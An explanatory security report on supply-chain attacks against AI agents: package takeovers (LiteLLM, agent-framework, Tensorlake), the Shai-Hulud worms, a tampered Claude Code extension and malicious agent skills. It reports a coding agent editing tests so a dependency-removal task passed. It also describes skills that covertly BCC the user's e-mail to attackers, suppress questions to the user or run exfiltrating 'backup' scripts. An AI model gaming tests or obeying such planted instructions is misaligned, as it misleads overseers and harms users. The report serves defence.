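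The model is weak because it assumes that every package is equally likely to become malicious. Attackers can choose their targets, and those who took over the Axios and LiteLLM packages presumably preferred ones with many users. Packages also share maintainers, so one stolen account can affect several of them. Popular packages get more scrutiny, which may shorten an attack, but even a short attack on one can reach many machines. Huang and colleagues found that a quarter of the frameworks' dependency declarations set no version limit, so a new installation can pick up a malicious release immediately.

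### OpenClaw from 645 packages to 300

OpenClaw grew quickly in early 2026 and then cut back its dependencies. The project measured the results itself by installing its published releases and counting each combination of package name and version once.

| Release | Installed packages | Compressed download | Size after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.26 | 645 | 23.6 MB | 575.7 MB |
| 2026.3.31 | 438 | 43.3 MB | – |
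| 2026.4.29 | – | – | 335.0 MB |
| 2026.5.22 | 401 | – | 1,020.6 MB |
| 2026.5.28 | 300 | 17.9 MB | 361.7 MiB (about 379 MB) |

Over February and March, OpenClaw's own package grew from 82.9 to 182.6 MB unpacked, which the project attributes to new chat channels, model providers, media functions and memory. Yet the number of installed packages fell by about a third between late February and the end of March. The project could have removed dependencies while adding features, or it could have copied other people's code into the main package, where it no longer counts as a separate package. A falling count is therefore weak evidence that an agent contains less third-party code.

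In spring, OpenClaw's maintainers began moving optional features into separately installed plugins. OpenClaw didn't depend directly on Axios, but its founder wrote that the incidents around npm had made the risk feel less theoretical. He worried about a dependency graph with "packages pulling packages pulling packages" and scripts that ran during installation.

OpenClaw's move toward plugins went badly at first. From release 2026.4.24, some installations got stuck in loops repairing plugin dependencies. Gateways slowed down, and the Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp channels became less reliable. By 2026.4.29, the problem was obvious, and some users went back to older versions. OpenClaw's founder explained that the project had moved too much toward plugins while still bundling or repairing too many of them, and that the repairs ran at startup as well as during updates.

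Those repairs were also a security concern because a program that can install packages whenever it starts can bring in new code from strangers even when the user has installed nothing. According to *Plugin dependency resolution*, OpenClaw now runs package managers only during explicit installations and updates. If a plugin's dependency is missing at start-up, the plugin fails with an error message instead of triggering a repair.

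In May, the maintainers added a shrinkwrap file, a list of exact dependency versions inside the published package. They wanted reviewers to see changes to transitive packages before a release and users to receive the same packages the project had tested, according to OpenClaw's documentation. In release 2026.5.22, the file led npm to build a large second tree of packages inside OpenClaw's own folder. It included the versions of canvas, a graphics package, for every supported platform instead of just the user's. The installation took up 1,020.6 MB, about three times as much as in late April. (npm 12 has since dropped support for such files, so OpenClaw's *Dependency locking* describes a different lock file for reviews.)

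The second tree wasted disk space but probably added much less to the attack surface than its size suggests. A duplicate package takes up space without adding an author to trust, and the package count was lower than in March. Duplicates do make repairs harder, since an update has to replace every copy of a flawed package.

Release 2026.5.28 had 300 packages, 71 fewer than the previous stable release and 53% fewer than in late February. It still contained a smaller second tree, which accounted for 259.7 of the installation's 361.7 MiB. As a result, the release took up more space than the April release even though the maintainers had removed many packages. These measurements come from installations with scripts disabled, so they omit anything an install script would have downloaded.

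### What moving features into plugins achieves

Release 2026.5.12 moved Slack, Matrix, WhatsApp and several model services out of the core. Someone who uses only Telegram loses nothing by this change and no longer installs the WhatsApp library Baileys or its dependencies. A malicious version of any of these packages wouldn't affect that person unless something else required the package.

As with NanoClaw's adapters, people who want the feature gain much less. A WhatsApp user must install the WhatsApp plugin and all its dependencies, so the total is probably more than 300. The published count is for an installation without optional plugins.

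Each npm plugin gets its own folder for dependencies, according to OpenClaw's documentation. This prevents version conflicts between plugins, but it can leave several copies of the same package on disk. Separate folders don't limit what the code can do, because plugins still run inside the Gateway's process.

OpenClaw's *Plugin inventory* distinguishes plugins that come with the core from official ones that users install through ClawHub or npm. When a feature moves from the core to the marketplace, users must find the official plugin among add-ons by strangers. A feature that nearly everyone uses may be safer in the core.

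### Removing unused packages

Coding agents declare many packages that their programs never use, and removing them seems like an easy improvement. Vangala and Malik recorded which files each program opened while it ran. In JavaScript, programs never loaded about 49% of the packages that agents had declared, and never touched about 22% of all installed packages. On tasks that needed only built-in functions, Claude Code still declared at least one outside package about 92% of the time. Codex did this much less often in Python and JavaScript.

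A package that didn't load during one run may still be necessary, for example to handle an unusual file format or an error that didn't occur. A maintainer has to search the code and test the less commonly used functions before removing the package.

The security gain from removing an unused package depends largely on whether install scripts are allowed. If they are, the package can do harm as soon as npm installs it, but it can do very little if scripts are blocked and nothing loads it. Either way, removal leaves less to review and fewer security alerts to investigate. For agent-written programs, it may be easier to ask the agent to use built-in functions from the start, although Vangala and Malik did not test whether that instruction works.

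### Rewriting packages with built-in functions

Ding and Stevens used language models to help develop zerodep, a collection of 44 Python modules that imitate popular packages using only the standard library that comes with Python. Each module is a single file that developers can copy into their project. Thirty-nine of the modules have a direct counterpart among existing libraries. Those libraries brought in 88 different packages, with 128 maintainer accounts and 1.46 million lines of code.

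The attack surface shrinks, but not to the zero reported in the comparison. Someone still wrote the replacement, and anyone who copies it must trust that person or read the file. Reading it is realistic because the median module is 31 KB. The original packages had no known vulnerabilities in the versions tested, so the benefit comes from having fewer people to trust and less code to check.

Nineteen modules were consistently more than twice as fast as the originals, mostly because they left out layers that simple uses don't need. Six were consistently less than half as fast, because the originals relied on compiled code. The encryption module was 300 to 17,000 times slower than the original when it used only Python, but a version that called the system's OpenSSL program was faster.

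Correctness is harder to judge. All 44 modules passed the project's own tests, which compared their output with that of the original packages. Ding and Stevens also ran generated modules against human-written tests that the models had not seen. The module for YAML, a common configuration format, passed all 67 tests, but the one for Markdown passed 80 of 110 and the one for retrying failed operations passed 7 of 36. Many of the failures came from differences in names and parameters, which a developer would notice quickly. But if a parser handles an unusual input slightly differently, the difference could go unnoticed for months, and in an agent that input may come from an attacker.

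Pydantic, the most widely shared package in the framework study, is a poor candidate for replacement. Zerodep's substitute omits some rarely used checks and is among the six slower modules. Replacing pydantic in a developer's own code also wouldn't remove it from the agent if the agent's framework requires it. The same limit applies to any transitive dependency, because the developer who wants to remove it usually doesn't control the code that needs it.

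Rewriting works best for small, stable functions, such as reading a settings file. The drawback, as with NanoClaw's customized copies, is that the project has to find and fix its own mistakes, and warnings about the original package may not cover them.

Coding agents can now do much of the rewriting needed to remove dependencies, but the program may not behave as before even when a run succeeds. In *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026) asked an agent to remove the dependencies of Flask, a Python web framework. In two runs, it removed all 64 that it had listed, including 27 that it had first judged unsafe. Twelve of the 64 disappeared when the agent removed another package. Of the other 52, it replaced only 13 with local or built-in code. It copied the source of another 13 into the project, which protects against future hostile releases but leaves the same code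 to maintain. In 17 cases, it removed or simplified the feature or development tool that needed the package.

The build and tests passed, but the agent had edited tests in 57 of the 64 cases, and at least one edit changed what the original test expected. Kitada and colleagues recommend that a full study use the project's original tests and prevent the agent from changing them.

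## When a trusted package or extension is taken over

Using fewer dependencies means trusting fewer publishers, but an attacker can still take over one of the remaining packages. Most malware on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, arrives in new packages, often with names similar to those of popular ones. In a takeover, the attacker instead adds malicious code to a package that people already use. The package's name, publishing account and download figures are all genuine, so the usual checks before installation don't detect the attack.

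PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains how one takeover can lead to another. An attacker obtains a project's publishing credentials, often an API token (a secret string that lets a program upload new versions without anyone logging in), and uploads a malicious release. Computers that fetch the newest version install it. The malicious code runs during installation, or when Python or the agent next starts, and sends any credentials it finds to the attacker. If one of those computers belongs to the maintainer of another package, the stolen credentials may include that package's token, which the attacker can use to upload a malicious release of that package too.

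Often the affected computer is running unattended. Most large projects have a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that test the code and publish new releases. A pipeline may install every dependency afresh on each run, which makes it easy to get hostile code into. Because its last step needs permission to publish, it is also a good place to steal publishing credentials from.

### Keys to models and cloud accounts

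LiteLLM, the agent-related package with the best-documented takeovers, gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models. It therefore needs the user's key for each model provider. A stolen key is easy to turn into money because the provider bills its owner for whatever the thief runs. Companies also tend to run LiteLLM in the cloud accounts that hold their databases. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the security company Wiz, reports finding LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments, presumably those of Wiz's customers.

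After a second attack on LiteLLM in October, the thieves began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). They checked whether the credentials gave access to the language models Amazon hosts. The malware had also targeted agents' own accounts by searching for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor.

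Attackers also target packages outside AI. TeamPCP, the criminal group linked to the March attack on LiteLLM, also targeted two security scanners and a library for phone services. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, said the scanners and LiteLLM all run in places likely to hold valuable credentials. Agent packages tend to run in such places too, and many are also popular and quick to release new versions.

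### LiteLLM in March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free program that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026), TeamPCP held an access token stolen three weeks earlier through a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository. On 19 March, the group used it to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's component for build pipelines to hostile code, so even a pipeline that requested an older version by its label would receive that code.

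LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy to scan its code. The pipeline's script always installed the newest version of Trivy and did not verify a checksum, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), add two more causes. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment permanently held the tokens for publishing releases. Trivy only had to read source code, but it could also read those tokens. Dholakia and Jaff describe this as their present understanding, and PyPI names the same cause.

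On 24 March, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. The project's public repository contained no matching releases. In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 also included a startup file that Python processes every time it starts in the environment where the package is installed, even to run an unrelated program. The code collected login keys for remote servers, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, the code tried to read all stored secrets and install itself on every machine.

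Callum McMahon, an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, noticed the attack because his computer ran out of memory. An MCP plugin in his code editor, Cursor, had installed the new version of LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, without his asking for it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) attributes the crash to a bug in the malware. Its startup file launched another copy of Python, which processed the same file and launched another, until the machine stopped responding. The theft would have been much harder to notice without this bug. McMahon then traced the cause with the help of Claude Code.

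The project owner's account closed the public report of the attack as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam, so FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the account. The closure and spam would have made it hard for people to find information about the attack on the project's own page.

### How long the March releases were live

The sources differ on how long the two versions were available to install. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI, Wiz and an alert by NHS Digital (2026), the technology body of England's health service, give more than two and a half hours but differ on the clock times.

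| Source | First upload (UTC) | Quarantine (UTC) | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 10:39 | – | about 40 minutes |
| PyPI | – | – | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Wiz | about 8:30 | 11:25 | about 2 hours 55 minutes |
| NHS Digital | 10:39 | 13:38 | 2 hours 59 minutes |

PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. Its timeline shows the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before that report.

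The download count also rules out the 40-minute figure. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, but all versions of LiteLLM together normally reach only about 1,700. Over 152 minutes, it is about 780 a minute, or 46% of normal traffic, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations fetch the newest version automatically. The shorter figure may come from mixing two timelines, since 10:39 to 11:25 is 46 minutes.

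Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen data, nevertheless repeated the 40-minute figure in August when it analysed a 153 GB archive from the attack. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the archive held 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 sets of data from build pipelines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, counted nearly 2,500 exposed organizations and stressed that these were not confirmed break-ins.

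People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because its build instructions pinned the version of each dependency. Anyone who already had an older version and did not update that day was also unaffected.

Three days later, TeamPCP apparently used stolen credentials again to publish hostile versions of Telnyx, the library for phone services, which stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. The next well-known package to be taken over was Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. Prismor's *TrapDoor* page lists a 31 March analysis of the Axios takeover, which was among the npm incidents that prompted OpenClaw to cut dependencies.

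### LiteLLM in October 2026

After March, LiteLLM's maintainers tightened their release process by replacing the permanent PyPI token with short-lived ones, signing their Docker images and letting only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, publish releases, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Yet on 21 October, the project's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to LiteLLM (2026).

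The attack traces back to 27 May, when somebody committed a file containing the master key of an experimental LiteLLM service to a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked that one, according to the project's analysis in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the service and found a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner. With that token, the attacker ran workflows that exposed the tokens of two engineers.

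The rule about the office laptop might still have stopped the release, but the team had relaxed it that week because customers needed daily fixes. The new rule let any engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

The October attack was harder to defend against than the one in March, when a careful user could have noticed that the PyPI release had no counterpart in the public repository. In October, the project's real pipeline built the package, and its signature was valid. A signature can prove which pipeline built a file, but not that the people who started the pipeline were who they appeared to be. This time, several of the Docker image's tags, including the one for the latest version, also delivered the malicious build for about two and a half hours.

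### The Shai-Hulud worms and Tensorlake

Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that has repeatedly hit npm, automates the steps of the LiteLLM attacks, each of which a person could carry out by hand. When it finds a publishing token, it lists the packages that the token's owner can publish and tries to republish them with a copy of itself inside. If it infects a developer who publishes thirty packages, it can infect all thirty without the attacker choosing any of them.

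The May 2026 wave, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, reached more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including client libraries of the model developer Mistral AI. In a *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM said its users were safe because it calls Mistral's service directly and doesn't include Mistral's library. This is a small example of the benefit of having one fewer dependency.

TanStack, a collection of web development tools, accounted for 42 of the packages. The attackers ran code inside the project's release pipeline and took a short-lived publishing token from its memory, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). The hostile packages therefore carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The maintainers found that nobody had stolen an npm token from them. A researcher at StepSecurity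 called Mini Shai-Hulud the first documented npm worm to produce packages with valid provenance. LiteLLM's pipeline signed a hostile release five months after the TanStack attack.

The worm also added entries to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code that restarted it whenever the user opened either program. Deleting the infected package would leave these entries behind. Letting a coding agent run commands automatically at startup is convenient for its user, but malware can hide among those commands.

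Tensorlake sells isolated environments for running AI agents and the code they write. On 8 October 2026, version 0.5.144 of its npm development kit contained a Shai-Hulud worm. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) also connected the worm to an earlier campaign called ChainDrop. Tensorlake's isolation didn't help because developers install the kit on their own computers and build servers, outside the isolated environments. The worm ran as an install script, before anyone had used the product.

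Researchers detected the release after about 11 minutes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The law firm also reports that, in some circumstances, revoking a stolen GitHub token can trigger code in the worm meant to erase the owner's home directory. It would therefore be wiser to disconnect the infected machine first and then revoke the token from another machine, although victims are normally told to revoke everything at once.

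### Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents, through the project's official PyPI account. PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. Version 1.26.2 appeared two minutes later and stayed up for about eight minutes. The attacker evidently still had publishing access after the first quarantine.

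Both versions installed a startup file, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 had done, so the malware ran whenever Python started. They also installed the framework's genuine core, which still worked normally. The malware copied stored credentials and searched the settings of up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services, though nobody has confirmed that it received any. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) quotes StepSecurity's warning that replacing stored passwords would not cancel such tokens.

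There is still no explanation of how the attacker obtained publishing rights. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft made some repositories private during its investigation and could not say at the end of November when the framework's repository would reopen. This was Microsoft's second such incident in six months. In May, an attacker used a stolen PyPI token to publish three malicious versions of the company's durabletask package, according to SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* (2026).

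### Estimating the exposure

News reports usually give a package's total downloads, which says little about an attack that lasted minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) opens with hundreds of thousands of developers who rely on the package daily. Further down, it gives the average as about 6,900 downloads a day. If $d$ is the usual number of downloads per day and $t$ the number of minutes that a hostile version was available, a rough estimate of its downloads is

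$$E = \frac{d}{1440} \times t$$

At 6,900 downloads a day, agent-framework averages about 4.8 a minute. The two versions were available for 31 and 8 minutes, or 39 minutes in total, which gives roughly 190 downloads. TechRadar estimates about 150, apparently because it counts only the first 31 minutes.

This formula assumes that everyone who downloads the package gets the newest version. The two attacks on LiteLLM can be used to check the formula because the number of downloads of the malicious versions is known. The cloud security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 such downloads over 101 minutes in October. The table uses approximate weekly download figures from the time of each attack.

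| Hostile release | Usual downloads per minute | Minutes available | Estimate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 1,700 | 152 | 258,000 | 119,000 |
| LiteLLM, October | 2,280 | 101 | 230,000 | 49,000 |
| agent-framework | 4.8 | 39 | 190 | – |
| Tensorlake | 1.2 | 11 | 13 | – |

The reported number was 46% of the estimate in March and 21% in October. Perhaps more LiteLLM users had pinned their versions after the first attack, though the two counts may also differ in method. If agent-framework's users behaved similarly, about 40 to 85 downloads would be a better guess than 190. The true number could be higher if the attack happened during a busy hour, since the formula assumes downloads are spread evenly over day and night. Tensorlake's 11 minutes cover only the time until detection, so its figure is more likely to be too low.

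Even an exact download count could be higher or lower than the number of installations. Security companies and mirrors (servers that keep copies of a registry) download new releases automatically and may never run them, and a build pipeline may download the same package dozens of times a day. But one download can reach many computers if a company keeps a shared copy, and that copy can remain in use after the registry has removed the original.

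An installation doesn't always produce a victim, either. The code may never run, it may find nothing worth stealing, or a firewall may stop it from sending anything out. Hudson Rock's archive gives an idea of the difference in scale, with 118,829 sets of pipeline data from 2,488 domains, an average of 48 per domain. The number of sets is close to PyPI's 119,000 downloads, but this is probably a coincidence, because a large share of the archive had no identifiable owner.

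The harm to each victim varies just as much. Forty downloads of agent-framework on students' laptops might do very little harm, while a single download in the pipeline of another popular package could start the next attack. Faster detection leaves less time for such downloads, and a user who waits a few days before updating would have avoided every package release described here. Neither helps someone whose build server already installed a malicious release during the half hour it was available.

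### A hijacked OpenClaw plugin

Attackers can take over add-ons the same way they take over packages. In September 2026, three malicious versions of the MemOS Cloud plugin for OpenClaw appeared on npm. The plugin gives an agent long-term memory, and the project behind it had about 11,500 stars on GitHub. The malicious versions came from an account that had published genuine ones before, but they bypassed the project's normal build process, so Socket suspected that the account had been stolen.

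The malware ran when OpenClaw's Gateway started, and again each time a user's message triggered a memory lookup by the plugin. Like the others, it searched for credentials. But a plugin inside the Gateway can also see the conversation, and SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that this one exposed users' prompts to the attacker. Anyone who had typed a password or pasted a confidential document into the chat had to assume the attacker had it too.

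### The altered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, people who installed the Claude Code extension in Cursor could receive a version that Anthropic had not made. Cursor's marketplace offered it for just over 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to the company's statement in CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. That is more than four times as long as March's LiteLLM releases were live.

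The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It tried to add the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the computer, and it opened a connection the attacker could use to return later. It also reported the names, but not the contents, of settings that looked like passwords or cloud keys. The attacker could have used these names to decide which computers to return to. Cursor said a necessary step would have failed on most machines because it required administrator rights.

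Phorion, the security company that analysed the extension, at first mistakenly reported finding it on Open VSX, an independent marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) repeated the error. The mistake was easy to make because Microsoft does not let editors such as Cursor and Windsurf use its own marketplace, so they rely on Open VSX.

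Cursor confirmed that users had reached the malicious Claude Code extension "through our Cursor IDE extension marketplace", according to its notice as quoted in Business Today's *Cursor flags malicious Claude Code extension, up to 5,000 users affected*. Socket examined the registry records and the first claims about distribution, and also identified Cursor's marketplace as the distribution channel in *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026). Cursor found no evidence of tampering with Anthropic's official distribution. Phorion corrected its report on 31 October and added a second altered version, 2.1.312, according to menow.fr's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor*.

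Cursor shut down the marketplace and rebuilt it before putting it back online. This suggests that the attacker tampered with the marketplace itself rather than stealing Anthropic's publishing credentials, although none of these reports explains how the altered file got there. If the attacker did tamper with the marketplace, Anthropic's users would have received the hostile version even if the company had protected its own accounts and pipeline perfectly.

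Cursor's figure of 5,000 users is a maximum, though Business Today reported that the company had confirmed an impact on 5,000 people. Some of those users may never have loaded the extension, and on many other computers the remote login would not have worked. For those who did load it, uninstalling it isn't enough, because the attacker's key and startup entries may remain on the computer.

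## How malicious skills reach marketplaces and users

An attacker can publish a malicious skill openly under a new account, without the stolen credential or break-in needed to alter a trusted package or extension. The attacker then has to attract users, and the user or the agent has to follow the skill's instructions.

### Who may publish a skill

In early 2026, an author needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account to publish on ClawHub, according to Snyk, which sells security tools to developers. ClawHub did not ask authors to sign their skills, and nobody reviewed skills before they were published. The waiting period may have deterred some impulsive abuse, but an attacker could open several accounts and use them a week later.

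Some marketplaces, such as skills.rest and skillsmp.com, collect skills from public repositories without requiring a submission. On skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel, a skill's identifier consists of its GitHub organization, repository and skill name.

ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* notes that skill names have no namespaces to tell authors apart, so a malicious skill can take the name of a legitimate one. Anyone can also describe a skill as "official" or "verified", and each marketplace decides whether to check such claims.

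After the first malicious campaigns, ClawHub began scanning skills and blocking downloads of those it flagged, according to Unit 42. In June, when ClawHub had more than 70,000 skills, the security company HiddenLayer found that anyone with a GitHub account could still publish and that skills carried no cryptographic signature. Unit 42 also found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May, two of which delivered password stealers for macOS. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them, but an attacker can open a new GitHub account for free.

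### ClawHavoc

The largest early campaign on ClawHub was ClawHavoc, in January and February 2026. Koi (2026), a company that sells software for controlling what employees install, audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and named the campaign. It judged 341 of the skills malicious and attributed 335 of those to ClawHavoc because their tactics were nearly identical. Koi's report is narrated in the voice of an OpenClaw assistant called Alex, but the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding.

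Koi also grouped the skills by theme.

| Theme | Skills |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and wallet trackers | 111 |
| YouTube summaries, thumbnails and downloads | 57 |
| Finance and social media trends | 51 |
| Trading on Polymarket | 34 |
| Misspellings or variants of ClawHub's name | 29 |
| Automatic updaters | 28 |
| Gmail, Calendar and other Google office tools | 17 |
| Ethereum transaction fees | 15 |
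| "Lost" bitcoin | 3 |

The counts by theme are approximate, since they add up to 345, ten more than the campaign's total. Cryptocurrency and Polymarket, a betting site that uses it, make up 163, or nearly half. Cryptocurrency suits thieves because they can empty a wallet within minutes and the victim usually can't reverse the transfer. The YouTube and office tools had a wider audience.

Many of the skills differed only in a few random characters at the end of their names. Koi's list, for example, includes 24 versions of a Yahoo Finance skill. The attackers presumably wanted to fill the search results and have spares when ClawHub deleted a skill. Another skill, named clawhub, was disguised as the marketplace's own command-line tool. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a variant was still available and had nearly 100 installs.

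A user who opened one of these skills found professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section, which said the skill needed a helper program and explained how to get it. Windows users had to download an archive and run the program inside. Mac users had to copy a command from another website into their terminal. The helper program was malware, and the skill's promised function was a lure to get users to install it.

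The Hacker News (2026) reported that all 335 skills installed Atomic Stealer, a password stealer for macOS, but this applies only to Mac users. Windows users received a different program that could record keystrokes. Atomic Stealer's makers rent it out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, so whoever ran ClawHavoc didn't need to write any malware. Atomic Stealer takes passwords from the Mac's keychain and from browsers, the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram sessions, keys for logging in to other computers, and files from the desktop and documents folders.

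The skill's folder didn't have to contain any of this. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, summarized the problem as "The malware is the workflow," in a line quoted by Socket. When VirusTotal (2026) examined one of the Yahoo Finance skills, none of those programs flagged the file.

False prerequisites are an old trick that can fool people who don't use an agent, but an agent makes the trick more convincing. Snyk (2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks OpenClaw to check their Gmail. The agent suggests installing a Google skill, the user agrees, and the agent then says the skill needs another component and passes on the download link. Someone who would distrust a stranger's web page may well trust their own assistant. OpenClaw also runs shell commands without asking by default, so an agent could install such a component itself.

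Refusing to install prerequisites would have protected users from 338 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, namely the 335 in the main campaign and three that asked users to install a fake login tool. The other three caused harm during ordinary use. Two were working search tools for Polymarket that gave the attacker control of the computer when the user ran a search. The third, a supposed weather tool, sent OpenClaw's settings file, where users keep their keys, to an outside address.

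Other researchers counted the same wave differently. OpenSourceMalware found 386 malicious skills on ClawHub. VirusTotal traced 314 to a single account, hightower6eu, and the number was still rising. By 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, Koi's total was 824. These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. If VirusTotal's 314 are mostly the ones on Koi's list, one account published most of the campaign. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have hindered it more than a week's wait did.

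Koi promotes its own scanner in the same report, but outsiders could check much of the evidence because the company published the name of every malicious skill, the fingerprints of the malware files and the addresses of the attackers' servers. None of these counts shows how many people followed the instructions.

### Skills that steal data and skills that redirect the agent

ClawHavoc mostly used skills to get malware onto a computer, but a skill can also make the agent itself act against its user. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how common each approach was in January 2026. It is a separate study from *Agent Skills in the Wild* but used the same two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com.

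The researchers collected 98,380 skills and selected 4,287 with suspicious code or instructions. They ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys, and flagged 762 for behavior such as sending out the fake credentials or contacting undocumented addresses. Two researchers independently reviewed the flagged skills and confirmed 157 as malicious.

Of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code but did not try to override the agent's other instructions. Liu and colleagues call these Data Thieves because they were much more likely than the second type, Agent Hijackers, to collect credentials and send them away. The 16 Agent Hijackers overrode the agent's instructions without downloading outside code. Eight skills did both and 23 did neither, so the two types cover about four-fifths of the confirmed cases.

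One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). This is a share of skills, not of installations or victims, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a share of observed activity. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, in fields from finance to health care. All contained the same 26 lines of text, including a promise that the skill never transmitted the user's credentials, next to a command that downloaded and ran outside code.

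This publisher's skills heavily skew the balance toward Data Thieves. At least 83 of them ran downloaded code, and at most eight of those could also have overridden instructions, so the publisher made at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves. Among the 72 skills from everyone else, at most 35 (just under half) were Data Thieves and 14 to 16 (about a fifth) were Agent Hijackers. Redirecting the agent is therefore more common among attackers than 16 out of 157 suggests.

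One Agent Hijacker was an e-mail skill that instructed the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of the user's messages, without asking permission or mentioning the extra recipient. A skill for the chat service Slack instructed the agent not to use its tool for asking the user questions. Another was disguised as a safety feature that would make the agent more truthful. Liu and colleagues say that attackers use this type to gain control rather than data, but the e-mail skill stole its user's correspondence, so the types differ more clearly in their methods than in their aims.

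VirusTotal (2026) describes a malicious skill called wake-up that presented itself as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents and instructed each agent to recruit others. Its server recorded who had referred whom, and VirusTotal compares it to a pyramid scheme. Unlike the Shai-Hulud worms, wake-up could spread only if the next agent or its user accepted the invitation.

A few skills attacked the software around the model. One redirected every request for Claude through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read all the user's prompts and documents. Another copied a legitimate PowerPoint skill almost word for word but added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files. The copy did everything the original did, so a user had no reason to suspect it.

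Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful elements in the 157 skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in scripts. The brand-imitating publisher accounts for more than half of all the elements, so these percentages partly reflect one template.

Other researchers can obtain the labels and detection software and can request the malicious samples. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills, which Liu and colleagues treat as independent confirmation. This is fairly weak support, because a marketplace loses little by deleting a skill that researchers have reported.

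### A clean skill that turns malicious

Users often judge an unfamiliar skill by its number of installs because few can assess its contents. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a harmless skill and changing it later, as happened on skills.sh in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the case from repository histories and archived pages.

On 2 July, an account named karli-paperclip copied the entire public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into a GitHub organization with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, still identical to the originals, and one was listed with 2,264 installs.

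On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide to the copied skills. In it, the attacker instructed agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server, and described this as the only supported way to install Paperclip. The program searched 127 places on a Mac or Linux computer for login keys, cloud credentials, publishing tokens and coding agent settings, and sent what it found to the attacker.

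The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The agent opened the harmful guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, which is how progressive disclosure normally works. Several skills also referred the agent to others in the family, so a skill with no harmful text could still lead it to the guide. Reading a single SKILL.md would not have been enough to find the attack.

By 2 August, the marketplace's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. Zenity Labs warns that this is not a count of users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. Someone who installed six of the skills added six to the total. The highest counter for a single skill was nearly 300,000, so if the same people had installed every skill once each, the total would represent about 300,000 people. The counters may also include installs by the attacker, who had an obvious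 reason to inflate them.

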